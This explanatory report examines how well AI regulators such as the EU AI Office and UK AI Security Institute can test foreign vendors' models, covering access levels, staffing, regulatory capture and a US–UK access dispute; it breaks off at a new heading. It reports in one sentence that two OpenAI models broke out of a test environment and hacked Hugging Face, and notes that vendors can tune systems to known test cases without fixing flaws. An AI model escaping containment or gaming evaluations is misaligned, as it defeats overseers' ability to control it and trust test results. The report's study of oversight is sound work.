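# Regulators' technical capacity and their dependence on vendors' expertise in AI oversight

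## What must a regulator be able to do to oversee an AI system?

In AI oversight, a public body checks that the artificial intelligence systems used on its territory obey the law and do no unacceptable harm. The body may be a dedicated AI agency, a data protection authority, or a ministry that already regulates a field such as medicine or transport. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Regulators almost everywhere else therefore oversee foreign products, whose developers know far more about them than any official does. To do its job, such a regulator needs technical capacity, meaning the staff, model access, computing resources and legal powers to reach its own technical judgement.

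An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. An audit checks a system or a company against a stated requirement and ends in a finding. A suspension is an order to withdraw, restrict or block a system, for a time or until the vendor (the company that develops or supplies it) corrects a fault. Much of the literature conflates evaluations and audits. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), for example, counts exploratory evaluations as audits. The difference matters to a regulator because an evaluation may show that a system misjudged 17 cases in 100, but that number becomes grounds for an order only if a rule sets how many misjudged cases are too many.

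### Seven steps from complaint to correction

Suppose a health ministry buys a triage system from a foreign vendor. Patients type their symptoms into an app, which advises them to stay at home, book an appointment, see a doctor within a day or two, or go to an emergency department. After some months, families complain that the app advised relatives with severe asthma attacks to wait. The case is invented but plausible. In Rwanda, a national service called babyl used AI to help triage patients in almost 3.9 million consultations from 2019 to 2023 (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*). The ministry in this example has to notice the problem, obtain information, test the system, interpret the result, decide what to do, enforce its decision and check the correction.

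Complaints are a poor way to detect unsafe advice from the app. A patient whom the app wrongly keeps at home, and who recovers, has nothing to complain about, and the family of one who dies may never connect the death with the app. The ministry needs epidemiologists who can link the app's records to hospital admissions, and clinicians who can recognise a missed emergency. It cannot rely on published research instead. Alamoudi and colleagues searched more than ten years of research and found only four studies that measured the safety of AI triage on real primary-care patients. All four tools followed fixed rules rather than machine learning. The rate of under-triage (advice less urgent than the patient's condition requires) ranged from 2% to 17.2%, but the studies defined it differently, and none compared accuracy across social groups. A casual reading of the app's answers is not enough either.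 *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* reports repeated under-triage of urgent cases in a test on Japanese symptom descriptions. A reviewer who judged only whether the answers sounded plausible could easily miss these errors.

To obtain information, the ministry needs lawyers who can compel disclosure and engineers who know what there is to disclose, such as conversation logs, version histories and the vendor's internal test results. *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), a chapter from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, cites the policy analyst Alex Engler, who lists powers that many American agencies lack, including the authority to make companies retain data, code, models and documentation, and to subpoena them. Retention is easy to overlook, but a valid demand for the version that ran in March produces nothing if the vendor has already overwritten it.

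Testing a health AI system requires clinicians to write the cases, engineers to run them and statisticians to decide how many are needed. For example, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 patient descriptions, varied each in 16 ways and compared the 960 responses with urgency levels set by three physicians. The tool advised care within 24 to 48 hours, rather than a visit to the emergency department, in 33 of the 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%).

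That figure might lead a ministry to suspend the product the same day, but it is based on 64 responses to four descriptions of two conditions, asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The tool made no such errors in 128 responses to four textbook emergencies, such as stroke. The test's format also mattered. Ramaswamy and colleagues had required a single letter from A to D. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) put their own asthma case to five frontier models. Three of the five recommended emergency care in every trial when they could answer freely, but in only 0% to 24% of trials when they had to choose a letter.

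That result does not clear ChatGPT Health, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test. On the original emergency descriptions the effect was reversed, with under-triage at 17% in the original format and 50% in free text. Every one of those free-text "errors" was advice to seek care the same day, which the scorers had placed in the 24-to-48-hour category. So a ministry could misuse either study, the first to justify a ban and the second to dismiss the complaints. Interpreting them takes people who understand measurement, which is a different skill from medicine or programming. Asking the system how sure it is does not replace that skill. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6% of the chatbots' confidence ratings were high, including those for all 23 emergencies that they under-triaged.

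The ministry cannot decide whether to allow the app from test results alone. It also has to compare the app with what patients would use without it. If the alternative is a telephone line that nobody answers, a flawed app may still prevent more harm than it causes. The decision takes clinical judgement, knowledge of the local health service and a legal threshold. Enforcing it takes lawyers, as well as engineers who know where the system runs, because removing an app from a store does not remove a copy of the same model from a hospital's booking software.

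Finally, a regulator must be able to check whether a vendor's fix works. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that developers who know the test cases can adjust a system's answers to those cases without correcting the underlying flaw. The regulator therefore needs new cases that the vendor has not seen. It also needs to keep testers on staff, because any later update can change the system's behaviour again.

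### What each level of access can reveal

How much the ministry learns from a test depends on how much of the system its evaluators can examine. Researchers describe these levels of access with three terms from software testing.

| Access | What the evaluator receives | What it can reveal about the triage system | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to the evaluator's queries | Emergencies that the system under-triages; effects of wording, age or language | Failures in cases that nobody tried; the cause of a failure |
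| Grey-box | Some internals or documentation, such as the probability of each possible answer | How close a "wait" came to being an "emergency"; gaps in the vendor's own tests | Most of the internal computation; whatever the vendor leaves out of the documents |
| White-box | The weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and code, with the ability to retrain the model | Worst-case inputs that an automated search finds; faults that ordinary queries do not trigger | How patients act on the advice; any guarantee that no fault remains |

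Casper and colleagues treat documents, training data and internal test reports as a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, because a vendor could provide a model's weights without these materials, or these materials without the weights.

Black-box testing can prove that a system has a failure, but it cannot rule failures out, because the possible inputs are practically endless. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) still defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because it yields evidence about the actual system and the auditor need not know how the system works inside. The ministry can confirm the families' complaint with black-box access, but it would want more to conclude that the vendor's fix has removed the fault in general. Ramaswamy and colleagues found, for instance, that when relatives played down the symptoms, the share of borderline cases in which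 the advice shifted rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. An evaluator can count such shifts by querying the system. With white-box access, the evaluator could also look for the influence of the relative's remark inside the model, though Casper and colleagues conceded in 2024 that the methods for this were imperfect.

Deeper access carries risks for the vendor. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that even the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers can let an outsider work out its size and design. The paper argues that vendors can contain most of this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting evaluators work through a controlled interface or on site.

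Short time limits also restrict what evaluators can test. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues observe that evaluators with three weeks or less usually have to rely on existing tests. This is a particular problem for small states, because existing tests may not cover their languages and common diseases.

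### People, access, computing resources and legal power

Stein and colleagues distinguish an auditor's capacity (staff and money) from its competence and its access to information. For a regulator facing a foreign vendor, it is more useful to distinguish between people, access, computing resources and legal power. A surplus of one rarely makes up for the absence of another.

To oversee an AI system, a regulator needs legal power, specialists, access to the system and, for some work, computing resources. If it has legal power but no specialists, the vendor can comply in full with a demand for documents by sending several thousand pages that no official can interpret. Specialists without access can't test the system themselves. Fraile Navarro's team in Sydney, for example, tested other models because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT Health in their region, and took their figures for the product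 itself from their American colleagues' data. Computing resources hardly matter for black-box work, since a few thousand queries run on the vendor's machines, but a regulator that receives the weights of a large model needs hardware to run them. Without legal power, a regulator that has everything else can still report its findings, but the vendor is free to ignore them.

Specialist staff are probably the hardest requirement to meet quickly. A legislature can grant a power in one session, but von Knebel reports in *Bridging the Expertise Gap* that regulators struggle to recruit specialists, whom private companies pay more.

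### Four kinds of dependence

A regulator that lacks one of these parts has to borrow it, and the risk varies with the lender.

The ministry spends least if it relies on the vendor's own tests, but it then sees only what the vendor chose to measure and show. Charnock and colleagues mention developers who publish only results from tests run with safeguards in place, which makes a system look less dangerous than it would be once users get around them. Even professional evaluators sometimes have to take a company's word. OpenAI attested to METR, an independent evaluation group, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This offers some reassurance, but METR could not check it.

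Hired evaluators bring skill and some independence, but they also have an interest in winning the next contract. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which proposes that governments license private regulators to oversee AI companies, acknowledges that these regulators might collude with the companies they supervise. It adds that governments would still need more technical expertise of their own to oversee the private regulators. A ministry that hires evaluators therefore still needs experts of its own, though fewer than it would otherwise.

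Foreign specialists and people on loan from industry work inside the ministry and under its orders. Their judgement is formally the ministry's own, but the ministry loses it when they leave. Von Knebel warns that borrowing expertise without building any internally may deepen dependence over time. The evidence on loyalty is mixed. Von Knebel cites some studies in which industry preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, and others in which commissioners who later joined industry grew friendlier to it in their final year of office.

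Dependence on a foreign government's permission is different because the ministry cannot end it by becoming more skilled. If the vendor's home state controls who may examine the model, the ministry can lose access for reasons unrelated to triage, such as a trade dispute.

### How honest officials lose their independent judgement

The triage vendor knows much more about its system than the ministry does, including what data it used, which failures it found and which of those it left unfixed. Economists call this information asymmetry. If the ministry hires an adviser, it will still need some of this knowledge itself to tell good advice from bad.

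People live with this problem whenever they see a doctor. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) recounts the philosopher John Hardwig's argument that such trust can be rational because experts cross-examine one another, and their open disagreements show outsiders where knowledge is settled. It also draws on a distinction between interactional expertise, which is enough to talk credibly with developers, and contributory expertise, which is enough to build systems. It argues that AI governance relies on the interactional kind, and that frontier AI undermines the conditions Hardwig's argument depends on. That last claim seems too strong for triage systems. The exchange between Ramaswamy's and Fraile Navarro's teams is the sort of cross-examination Hardwig had in mind, and an official could learn a lot from following it. But it happened because the first team released its cases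 and the product was already on the market. If the vendor builds a special version for one ministry, outside researchers may never examine it, leaving the official with only the vendor's account.

This is the usual route to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call it capture only when the outcome goes against the public interest and industry influence produced it. They regard some influence as desirable, because regulators need what companies know. They divide capture through information into three mechanisms. In the triage case, the vendor could persuade the ministry to measure waiting times rather than missed emergencies (agenda-setting), share its favourable test results and hold back the rest (information management), or answer each question with more material than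 the staff can read (information overload).

Information capture does not require bribery. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, a study centred on US environmental rules, argued that it can occur even when officials are determined to resist it and companies do not want to manipulate anyone. The law required agencies to consider everything they received, which gave an advantage to the parties who could afford to send the most. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how capture can begin even more innocently, when policymakers recognise their own ignorance and turn to those who know more, who happen to be the dominant companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that regulators in that position find it hard not to defer to the companies, and concludes that governments should not centralise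 AI regulation.

It is much less clear how often this happens in AI policy. Of the 17 policy experts Wei and colleagues interviewed, 15 named agenda-setting and nine named information management as ways companies exert influence, but these are informed opinions about the United States. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, but they state that their study does not measure how much capture occurs.

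The best evidence on the other side comes from *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US government consultations and proposed rules about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. This weakens the simplest version of Wagner's argument, in which companies win by flooding the public record. The finding is less relevant to the triage ministry, because a university can answer a company's claim with a contrary study in an open US consultation, but the ministry's correspondence with its vendor is private and the only test results in it are the vendor's.

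## How much technical expertise do AI regulators have?

A ministry that wants test results independent of the vendor needs people who can produce them. Governments employ few such people, and in Europe the experts and the legal powers are mostly in different institutions. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, can fine a company or order its model off the market, but only about 40 people work in its AI safety unit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff but does not enforce any law.

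The AI Office's headcount in the table comes from a Commission official who spoke to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Most of the other figures come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (about autumn 2025) and the AI Security Institute's website. The figures' dates differ by up to a year, so small differences between the two bodies' figures mean little.

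| | AI Office (EU) | AISI (UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal role | Enforcement: fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and orders to restrict or withdraw a model | Research and testing only |
| All staff | 145 (July 2026) | About 250 (August 2025) |
| Technical staff | Most of the roughly 40 people in the AI safety unit, plus an unknown number in other units | About 90 (August 2025); more than 100 (October 2026) |
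| Money | €46.5 million ($55 million) at the start | £100 million ($135 million) at the start; another £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| Pay | $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025 job postings, with little tax | Above normal civil service rates |
| Main tasks | Checking companies' compliance, evaluating models, writing guidance, coordinating national authorities | Evaluating frontier models, research on safeguards, advising government |

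Computing resources are the hardest item to compare. AISI describes its own as "substantial" without giving a quantity. A gap in computing resources matters little for black-box testing.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the standards agency NIST, which develops measurements and guidelines. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, made an early impression by hiring the well-known alignment researcher Paul Christiano as head of AI safety, as the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* noted in 2024. One prominent appointment doesn't measure capacity and can't be compared with the European headcounts.

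### The 36-person unit

A few days before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. Other counts of what appears to be the same unit are slightly higher. An official told Soares that week that the AI safety team had 38 people. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had earlier told the European Parliament that the team had more than 40, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Vacancies or the way the Commission counts temporary staff could explain these small differences.

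Roughly 36 people in the AI Office can examine a frontier model. The 34 people in the regulation and compliance team are also needed to bring a case. That team and the one that examines models have 72 members together, about half of the office. The other half work in four further teams. The office has many duties besides enforcement. The OECD lists coordination with European standards bodies as one of them. The European Commission has also given the office the AI Pact, a programme for companies, and the job of supporting a board of member states' representatives.

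Soares reported that the Commission had proposed 38 additional posts for the EU's AI Office, which still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the EU was "now expanding" the office by 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. Soares's account is probably the right one, since it mentions the budget decision still to come. These 38 posts are separate from the 38 people already in the safety team. In November 2025, the office was planning to hire 53 more people, partly to centralise enforcement, according to MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*.

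Past hiring plans have run late. In 2024 the Commission expected to need about 100 people, 20 of them transferred internally, with no additional money in the EU's long-term budget, according to meeting minutes reported by Euronews (2024). By that December the office had about 85 people, about 30 of whom worked on implementing the AI Act, according to Voss, a German member of the European Parliament. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. That would have brought the total to at least 160, but seven months after the deadline the office had 145.

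The number 160 also appears in a staffing demand from think tanks. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, traces it to a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026), a short Czech article, instead attributes the demand to an open letter from eight think tanks and dozens of experts. Researchers and civil society groups did send the Commission an open letter in July 2026, whose signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. But CERNAI, a University of Pavia research centre whose director signed the letter, describes it as a call to make full use of the enforcement powers and mentions no headcount. Pour Demain's report is therefore the safer attribution.

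The staffing demand is larger than it looks because it covers only the supervision of general-purpose models. It is best compared with the 72 people in the safety and compliance teams, not with the whole office. Voss had asked for even more, over 200 people working on the rules.

Whether 72 is too few depends on how many companies they have to watch. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, an average of fewer than two safety team members per company. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the July letter, concluded in Soares's article that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Christoph compares the office unfavourably with the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That team had more staff when it began enforcement and could draw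 on years of experience in competition cases.

With so few people, the AI Office is likely to depend on others to report problems. AI Founders expects enforcement to be selective and driven by complaints. *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*, 高's (2026) article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the Commission has opened three complaint channels, one each for the public, companies that build on others' models, and whistleblowers. Complaints are useful when someone outside the company can see the harm, but much less so for errors like the triage app's or for an accident inside a laboratory.

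The EU's AI Office faced its first test in July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post. More staff would have solved only part of this problem. The Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release, which put the incident in a legal grey area, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The newspaper also reported that the office was still building the technical expertise it needed for enforcement.

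In June 2026 the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to serve for two years, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The AI Office can ask panel members to carry out evaluations, and the EU's cybersecurity agency also provides support. But outside advisers do not replace permanent staff, who have to turn a finding into a case and follow it for years. Christoph also warns that the pool of independent people qualified to assess frontier models is even smaller than the AI Office's own unit.

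Much of the daily work does not involve testing. The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with companies its first tool of choice. Officials in these dialogues have to recognise evasive answers from engineers who know the models far better than they do. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, how these had affected the EU and what they had changed since. These are sensible questions, but the companies supply the answers. An open letter that month from Pour Demain and two other groups made the same objection to the rules as a whole. It argued that because companies themselves declare that they meet the most demanding obligations, the EU should build the capacity to verify their claims, including those about evaluation results.

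### Why the AI Office hires slowly

The most obvious obstacle is pay. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, and in some cases far more, according to Transformer. That is at least eight times the top of the salary range the AI Office advertised. A small budget increase would not close the gap, because paying each of the 38 people in the office's safety team $1 million for one year would cost about 70% of the €46.5 million with which the office started.

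But the pay is not low by ordinary standards. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Transformer that in almost any other sector people would consider these good salaries. Some specialists have accepted them. The safety unit's first member, Jan Brauner, came from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, and Simon Möller joined from Google. The Commission also recruited 27 "technology specialists" for the office in two rounds of hiring. A regulator needs only enough good people who want the work for reasons other than pay, so it doesn't have to outbid other employers for every expert.

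Recruitment at the AI Office takes several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Transformer that candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. The most senior posts were the slowest to fill. The Centre for Future Generations complained in 2024 that the office still lacked a head for its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser more than 100 days into its setup. Both posts remained vacant when Transformer reported in 2025, months after applications for the adviser's post had closed.

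Commission staff must also be EU citizens, and the Commission faces political pressure to balance them among the 27 member states. András Baneth, a specialist in EU staffing, doubted that any fixed rule required this balance and described it as an implicit wish. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface thought the pool of European AI talent was very small in any case. Many of the best people move to the United States for higher pay, or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

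It is hard to tell how much each of these obstacles contributes, because the pay scale, the slow procedure and the citizenship rule all affect the same applicants, and none of the people Transformer interviewed had data on who turned down an offer and why. The British case helps a little, because AISI relaxed all three.

### AISI's exemptions

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces AISI to a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak announced the institute that November. According to the Centre for Future Generations, in less than three months the institute had hired people with a combined 50 years of technical experience at frontier laboratories.

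The government gave AISI unusual freedom to do this. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but it can pay more than typical civil service posts, and it accepts applicants of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. Ian Hogarth, its chair, told Transformer that the government had deliberately spared it much of the usual bureaucracy. AISI tells applicants on its website that this structure lets it "operate like a startup". It also offers them priority access to the best models, which is hard to get elsewhere in government, although AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* relays a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model.

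On 23 October 2026, the UK government announced another £120 million ($161 million) for AISI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is more than the institute received at the start and nearly three times the AI Office's initial budget. The announcement did not say how many years the money has to last, so the figure can't be treated as an annual budget.

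AISI's narrower role partly explains Britain's advantage in hiring technical staff. AISI does not have to write guidance, answer companies' legal questions or prepare decisions that will survive in court, so it can fill its posts with people who study models. Uuk made this point to Transformer, though he still found it hard to understand why the AI Office was so much less ambitious. London also has a large AI industry to recruit from. A state without one might attract far fewer applicants even if it copied AISI's pay and nationality rules.

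### What an in-house team can find

The AI Security Institute reported that it had studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. Its cyber evaluations are probably the clearest example of work that a government could not do by reading a vendor's documents. The institute simulates multi-step cyber-attacks and tests whether a model can complete them from start to finish. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of these simulations, the institute reported.

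The AI Security Institute can also compare different vendors' models. It tested the cyber capabilities of leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, against those of closed models. It found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

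A vendor can restrict or withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. If the estimate holds, officials have perhaps half a year after a worrying cyber capability appears in a closed model before it appears in an open one. The estimate also needs regular updating, because a regulator that had bought the tests once, in 2025, and kept no one to repeat them would now think it had more time than it does.

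An in-house team can also warn its own government directly. On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). He read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was no reliable proof that current safety methods would work on more powerful systems, and that these methods had "significant limitations" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,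 calls for global action*, 2026).

The letter had an immediate political effect. Burnham set out four principles for an international agreement, including checks by independent experts who might work inside the laboratories. But he also told the committee that he had intervened partly because of conversations with the leading companies, including Anthropic, some of which were worried themselves. Because the government's experts and the industry broadly agreed, it is difficult to say how much AISI's judgement added. A case in which the companies disagreed with AISI would be a better test of its influence. AISI could advise the prime minister that safety methods were inadequate, but it could not order a company to improve them.

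### Movement between laboratories and governments

The people who give this advice often come from the companies they assess. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind. Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before becoming AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. She became AISI's vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). People with this background know what a laboratory's internal tests look like and which documents to ask for. They may also share the laboratory's assumptions about which risks are worth measuring. Sharing those assumptions would be a form of information capture, even if no one acted in bad faith, but the evidence on AISI's hiring does not show whether this has happened.

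Public bodies also compete with each other for specialists. Friederike Grosse-Holz left AISI for the AI Office's safety unit, while at least two people moved from the AI Office to AISI in 2025, according to Transformer's reading of LinkedIn profiles. These moves may do Europe little harm, since the expertise stays in the public sector, but losing two people would be noticeable in a unit of 40.

The AI Security Institute's leadership has changed too. One of its earlier pages lists Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, as interim director. By November 2026, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were signing letters as directors. These are individual cases and do not give a turnover rate. Data on how long technical staff stay, and what share of leavers join companies they had tested, would better show whether a team is keeping its expertise.

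A more direct conflict of interest arises when officials take jobs in industry. Matt Clifford, who chairs ARIA, a British research funding agency, took a senior role at Anthropic and kept the chair. Onwurah, the MP who heads the House of Commons science committee, asked the government what assessment it had made beforehand and what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between ARIA and Anthropic. She also asked whether some conflicts were too serious to manage by having the person step aside from particular decisions. ARIA does not regulate AI, but an AI regulator would have to answer the same questions, probably more often. A strict ban on moving to industry would protect the regulator's information but deter some of the applicants it most needs.

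### National authorities and poorer states

The AI Office enforces only part of the AI Act. National authorities have to enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems, those whose use could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. A foreign triage app would normally be their responsibility. Member states were supposed to name a single point of contact for this work by 2 August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission that they had done so, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高.

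A named contact point may have no engineer or clinician on its staff, so at most eight states had shown themselves ready by this measure. However, the authorities now have more time, because the EU has postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. If national recruitment takes as long as the AI Office's, states that want experienced staff by then should already be hiring.

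All of these bodies belong to rich countries or to the EU, so their headcounts don't show what an AI regulator in a low- or middle-income country can do, but their salaries and hiring problems give a rough idea of the difficulties it would face. Ten specialists at the top of the AI Office's pay range would cost $1.2 million a year, before any spending on computing or laboratory tests. A poorer state could pay local salaries instead, but people who can evaluate a frontier model can also work abroad, and the EU already loses many of them to the United States. A citizens-only hiring rule would also restrict a small country much more than it restricts the Commission, which can recruit from 27 member states.

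Such a state would gain little by building a smaller AISI. It needs a few clinicians, a statistician and an engineer who can run several hundred cases and read the results critically. They could find out whether a triage app recognises severe asthma in the local language without simulating cyber-attacks. Such a team is more realistic to hire, and local clinicians would know the patients better than anyone in London or Brussels. The state would have to depend on an institute with a larger team for the cyber risks of the underlying model.

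## Can a regulator test a foreign company's model if the company or its government refuses?

A small state that leaves the cyber risks of frontier models to a larger institute abroad depends on that institute getting access to the models. In September 2026 even AISI, with its large technical staff, could not get access to some of them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI relies on companies' goodwill and cannot compel them to share a model, and that only legislation could change this.

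Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses. Voluntary agreements have so far led to much more testing than legal powers have, but a company or its government can end an agreement without giving a reason. A law makes refusal expensive for the company, but it helps a regulator much less when the company's own government forbids access.

### The dispute between London and Washington

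On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cybersecurity policy. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

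A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to secure US systems before the companies shared the models with partners. The official also said the government was asking "because they're American companies", and that this had been its policy with every new frontier model. The companies' nationality would justify a delay of any length, not just the limited time needed to secure US systems.

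The dispute affected several models. On 1 September Anthropic had launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and life sciences, without giving it to AISI. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) treats these three as the models US officials wanted to review first, but neither company confirmed this.

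Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, which concluded that the company appeared to have complied so far. Anthropic had written in its launch announcement that only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Its behaviour is harder to interpret because, Jones reports, AISI tested its Astra model in the same week that Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1. If the White House's policy covered every new frontier model, US agencies must have finished with Astra first. Otherwise the policy was looser than the official suggested.

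It is also unclear whether the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that it did. But the model came out more than three weeks before Politico's report, and the date of the request is not public. Anthropic may have received the request before the release, followed an existing understanding with the government, or made the decision on its own.

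The dispute ended informally, as it had begun. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, so US developers could again give AISI early access. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher, citing the Telegraph, credits behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and writes that the reversal also covered Google DeepMind.

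Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days until the US restored access, but they measure the time between two newspaper reports, and the real gap was probably longer. By 11 October, Mythos 5.1 had been in use for 40 days.

AISI, like any regulator, can still test a model as a paying customer once the company puts it on general sale. But a customer gets the model with its safeguards on, and too late to influence the release. This option would not have worked for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic did not offer it to British organisations.

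### Washington's other controls

The request to withhold models from AISI was milder than the export controls the US government imposed in June 2026. The Department of Commerce had become concerned that users could bypass the guardrails on Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. After the government imposed the controls, Anthropic pulled both models, Gold reported for CNN in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. The government later lifted the restrictions.

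The same month, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

Formally, most of this was voluntary. In June, Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary process in which companies would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that the order ruled out turning the process into a licensing regime. US testers also depend on agreements with companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI became partners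 in May, joining Anthropic and OpenAI, which signed their first agreements in 2024.

The British and American testers therefore had much the same legal position towards the companies, but the US government could threaten export controls and had used them in June. The British government had nothing comparable. It also could not plan around the American review or know how long it might have to wait, because the White House finalised its testing framework in August and had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

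Britain has not given AISI a right of access in response. Butcher reports that Narayan was preparing amendments to a cybersecurity bill that would require companies running critical infrastructure to report more AI-related security breaches. The amendments would help the government learn of harm inside Britain, but they would not require a developer in San Francisco to share a model.

### Reasons for holding a model back

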